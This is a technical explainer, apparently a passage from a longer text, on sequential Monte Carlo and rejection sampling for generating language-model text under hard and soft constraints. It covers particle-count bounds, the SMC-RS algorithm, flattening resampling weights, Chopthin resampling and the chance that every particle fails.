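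For a hard constraint with the unmodified model as the proposal, $e^L$ equals $1/Z$, the average number of drafts that rejection sampling needs. A better proposal can greatly reduce this number. On the infilling task by Zhao and colleagues, the best proposal was 4.90 nats from the target and the worst was 19.85. If the weights behave as the theorem requires, the best proposal needs about 130 samples and the worst about 420 million, for passages of only 15 tokens.

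The divergence sometimes grows more slowly than the length. Chatterjee and Diaconis analyse random paths across an $n \times n$ grid, with $n$ steps up and $n$ steps right. The proposal picks each direction with equal probability until it reaches an edge, then follows the edge. This is token masking for the rule that a string must have equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The required number of samples is only about $\sqrt{\pi n}/4$, or between four and five for a string of 200 bits ($n = 100$). Masking rarely removes an option until near the end of these strings, so it causes little distortion.

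$e^L$ is only a guide to the order of magnitude. To bring the first term of the bound down to 0.1, $t$ must be about 9.2, which multiplies the number of samples by 10,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to optimize the constants. But the more familiar approach, which uses the variance of the weights, can give far more pessimistic estimates. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where the KL divergence is finite but the variance is infinite, because a few enormous weights dominate the variance.

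### How resampling makes the problem smaller

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that a user can either draw more samples or reduce the divergence by tempering, moving towards the target through a series of easier distributions. SMC is similar in that it corrects after each token only for what that token changed.

In the example from the start, each of 100 words obeys a rule with probability 0.95. Suppose SMC runs five particles, checks each word and replaces any particle that fails with a copy of one that passed. The run fails only if all five particles break the rule at the same word, which has a chance of about 1 in 3 million per word, or 1 in 30,000 for the whole text. The five particles write 500 words in total, compared with nearly 17,000 for rejection sampling with complete drafts.

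This works because the checker detects each violation immediately. If it could check only finished text, five particles would have a 3% chance of producing a valid text, the same as five independent drafts.

### Conditions under which SMC works

Few theorems tell a user how many particles are enough for a given error. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved one for SMC that draws tokens from the unmodified model and weights them with a twist function. It has two conditions:

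1. The target never makes a next token more than $C$ times as likely as the model does.
2. At every length, the distribution over prefixes that the twist function implies is close to the target's. If these distributions are $\pi_t$ and $g_t$, the average of $g_t/\pi_t$ over prefixes from the target is at most $D + 1$.

For texts of $T$ tokens and $N$ particles, the total variation distance between the output and the target is then at most

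$$\sqrt{\frac{T^2\, C\, (D + 1)}{N}}$$

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts.

The proof starts from the fact that weighting each run's output by its $\hat{Z}$ would make the average over runs match the target exactly. Users don't apply these weights, so the error comes from the variation in $\hat{Z}$, and the distance is at most $\mathbb{E}|\hat{Z} - Z|/(2Z)$. In the five-bit example with one particle, $\hat{Z}$ is 1 or 1/16 with equal probability and $Z$ is 17/32. The formula gives 0.44, exactly the gap between returning 00000 half the time and returning it 1 time in 17. The rest of the proof shows that each token adds a random error to $\hat{Z}$ that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and that these errors add up over $T$ tokens.

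The bound is a very loose guide to choosing $N$. With a perfect twist function, $C = 2$ and 100 tokens, it requires two million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1. The first condition can also fail badly for hard constraints. If a text must still include "amazing" and has room for only one more token, the target gives that token probability 1, while the model might give it 1 in 100,000.

The proof also leads to a remedy: accepting a finished run with probability proportional to $\hat{Z}$ and otherwise starting again. In the five-bit example, this means always accepting strings that start with 1 and accepting 00000 with probability 1/16, which gives the exact target with a single particle. In general, if the twist function is never wrong by more than a fixed factor, restarting makes the error fall exponentially as the number of particles grows.

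### An error that a perfect twist function does not prevent

Golowich and colleagues also found that SMC can fail on long texts even with the ideal twist function. In their example, the model writes random bits and the target makes each bit a 1 with probability 2/3. Under the twist function, a particle that adds a 1 therefore gets twice the weight of one that adds a 0.

SMC divides each weight by the total over all particles, so a particle's chance of survival depends on what the others drew. If they all drew a 1, the extra weight on a 1 makes no difference. With ten particles, each bit of the output is a 1 with probability 0.651 instead of 0.667. The error is small for one bit, but over 10,000 bits it gives about 6,514 ones instead of 6,667, while ordinary random variation is only about 47. In general, the number of particles has to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the output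 length.

Their modified algorithm, SMC-RS, avoids this by rejecting individual extensions. It picks a random particle, draws a token from the model, and keeps the result with a probability proportional to the change in the twist function. It repeats this until it has $N$ new particles. In the example, it keeps every 1 and half of the 0s, so each bit is a 1 exactly two thirds of the time, regardless of the other particles. One particle is enough if the twist function is perfect.

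The same holds for SMC with a proposal that includes the twist function, as in Zhao et al. That approach needs a twist value for every token in the vocabulary, while SMC-RS, like AWRS, evaluates only the tokens it draws. SMC-RS can still be slow if the target strongly favours a token that the model rarely generates, because it then rejects most draws.

### A limit on methods that do not look ahead

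With an imperfect twist function, no method of this kind can use a fixed number of particles for texts of every length. Golowich and colleagues proved this for "myopic" methods, which choose the prefixes to keep without using scores of longer ones. They allow the twist function to be wrong by a factor of up to $e^3$, or about 20. For long enough texts, a myopic method with at most

$$\frac{\log T}{4 \log \log T}$$

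particles can then miss most of the target. In some cases, it almost never returns a text from a set that has at least half of the target's probability.

The proof constructs a hard example for each number of particles, using the example for $N-1$ particles to build the one for $N$. With one particle, the twist function indicates which bit is more likely under the target only after the particle's bit has been chosen, so it can't guide the choice. With $N$ particles, the text consists of blocks, and the twist function doesn't indicate the more likely first bit of a block until the block ends. If all the particles have the same first bit, they may all be wrong. If their first bits differ, at most $N-1$ particles have the right one, and the rest of the block contains the example designed to make that many fail. Repeating this over many blocks makes failure very likely.

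This worst-case result has no direct use at ordinary lengths, since the formula gives about 1.3 particles for a million tokens. But it shows that lookahead (scoring possible continuations before deciding which prefixes to keep) could provide something that better resampling alone can't.

### What the theory predicts for real models

Golowich and colleagues tested their two conditions on the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. They gave it one prompt and used SMC to imitate its output under another. They could measure the error because they could also sample directly under the second prompt. In one set of 50 cases they varied the accuracy of the twist function, and in another the distance between the two prompts' distributions. Both quantities clearly predicted the error of SMC with 32 particles.

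The theory did much worse at predicting correct answers. On most problems from MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, SMC guided by a reward model was at least as accurate as choosing the best of 32 independent drafts. The reward model scores unfinished solutions, so it acts as a twist function. But when the researchers sharpened or flattened its scores on ten of the problems, versions further from the ideal twist function often gave more correct answers.

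They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions but also some kinds of correct solution. Losing correct solutions makes the samples match the target distribution less closely, but whether that matters for a hard constraint depends on the use. A test generator needs the full variety of valid files, while a user who asks for a database query needs only one correct answer.

### Resampling too early

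Resampling helps only if promising prefixes get higher weights. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model for mathematics was overconfident about unfinished solutions. On 128 MATH500 problems, it scored solutions cut off at 1,000 tokens higher than their chance of ending correctly. The same error in every score would do no harm, since resampling depends only on relative weights. But the scores also differed too much between particles, so the particle set soon filled with copies of the few that scored highest early on.

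The remedy flattens the resampling probabilities during the first half of the steps whenever the effective sample size is at most half the number of particles. It can also look one step ahead by drawing a continuation of each particle, scoring it and including that score in the particle's weight.

On AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, flattening raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 26.6% to 38.9% with a limit of 12,000 tokens per solution. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, accuracy was 18.9% with flattening and 20.0% without it. Because the set is so small, the gain at 12,000 tokens amounts to only about four problems. Looking ahead raised average accuracy by another 0.6 to 2.2 points in four tests, but required an extra generation step per particle.

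Flattening appears to help more as the number of particles grows, at least between 2 and 32 particles, the range Giannone and colleagues tested on AIME. In all eight combinations of model and test year, its advantage was larger when the average gave more weight to the larger particle counts. Giannone and colleagues write that flattening helps most when there are few particles, but with only two there is little variety to preserve.

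Flattening also moves samples away from the target distribution unless the algorithm compensates for it. To compensate, the algorithm can resample with flattened weights and carry the remaining difference forward as a new weight. For a hard constraint, it must also keep the weight at zero for any particle that has broken the rule.

### Keeping unequal weights

The usual resampling methods give every surviving particle the same weight. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an existing algorithm called Chopthin, which only limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, to about 5.8 in the paper's tests. Chopthin deletes some of the lightest particles at random and raises the weights of the remaining light ones, leaves the middle ones unchanged, and splits the heaviest into equal parts.

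The four particles in the SMC steering example have weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. Systematic resampling, the standard method in the comparison, would delete the second particle 20% of the time, the third 40% and the fourth 80%. Chopthin always keeps the second and third, and deletes the fourth about 61% of the time. Like SMC steering, it preserves each particle's weight on average, so the target distribution stays the same.

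Ahmadi and colleagues tested Chopthin with 32 particles on three models and five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. The target was soft and favoured texts to which the model already assigned high probability. With Chopthin, the final set contained at least one correct answer more often in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an average of 15.2 of the 32 final texts were distinct, compared with 13.0 for systematic resampling, so more than half were still duplicates.

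Greater variety did not reliably produce better answers. When the program drew its final answer in proportion to the weights, Chopthin scored higher in seven combinations, lower in six and the same in two. It did better when the program chose the answer shared by the largest number of distinct texts, with nine wins, four losses and two ties. But a majority vote does not sample from the target distribution, and it needs answers that a program can compare, so it would suit a calculation better than a poem.

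Both this study and the one by Giannone and colleagues used reasoning problems with soft scores, so the size of these effects under hard constraints is unknown. A learned twist function can be overconfident in the same way, unlike a checker that never rejects a prefix that could still become valid.

### When every particle breaks the rule

An SMC run returns nothing if no particle satisfies the constraint. The chance of this is easy to calculate when the checker can't reject a particle before the end, because the particles are then independent drafts. The table uses the acceptance rates that Kim and colleagues measured for "amazing", before and after training the proposal.

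| Particles | Chance that all fail, original model | Chance that all fail, trained proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 58.4% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 79.4% | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | almost 0 |

A 99% chance of success takes about 2,000 particles with the original model and nine with the trained one. For rules like this, improving the proposal is much more effective than adding particles. A good twist function can have the same effect.

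Masking does not always prevent these failures, since every particle may reach the length limit before finishing or contain a violation that the checker detects too late. When a run fails, every weight is zero, so the program can detect the failure and retry with more particles or a different proposal. It also needs a limit on attempts, because failed runs look the same whether a rule is impossible to satisfy or just very hard.
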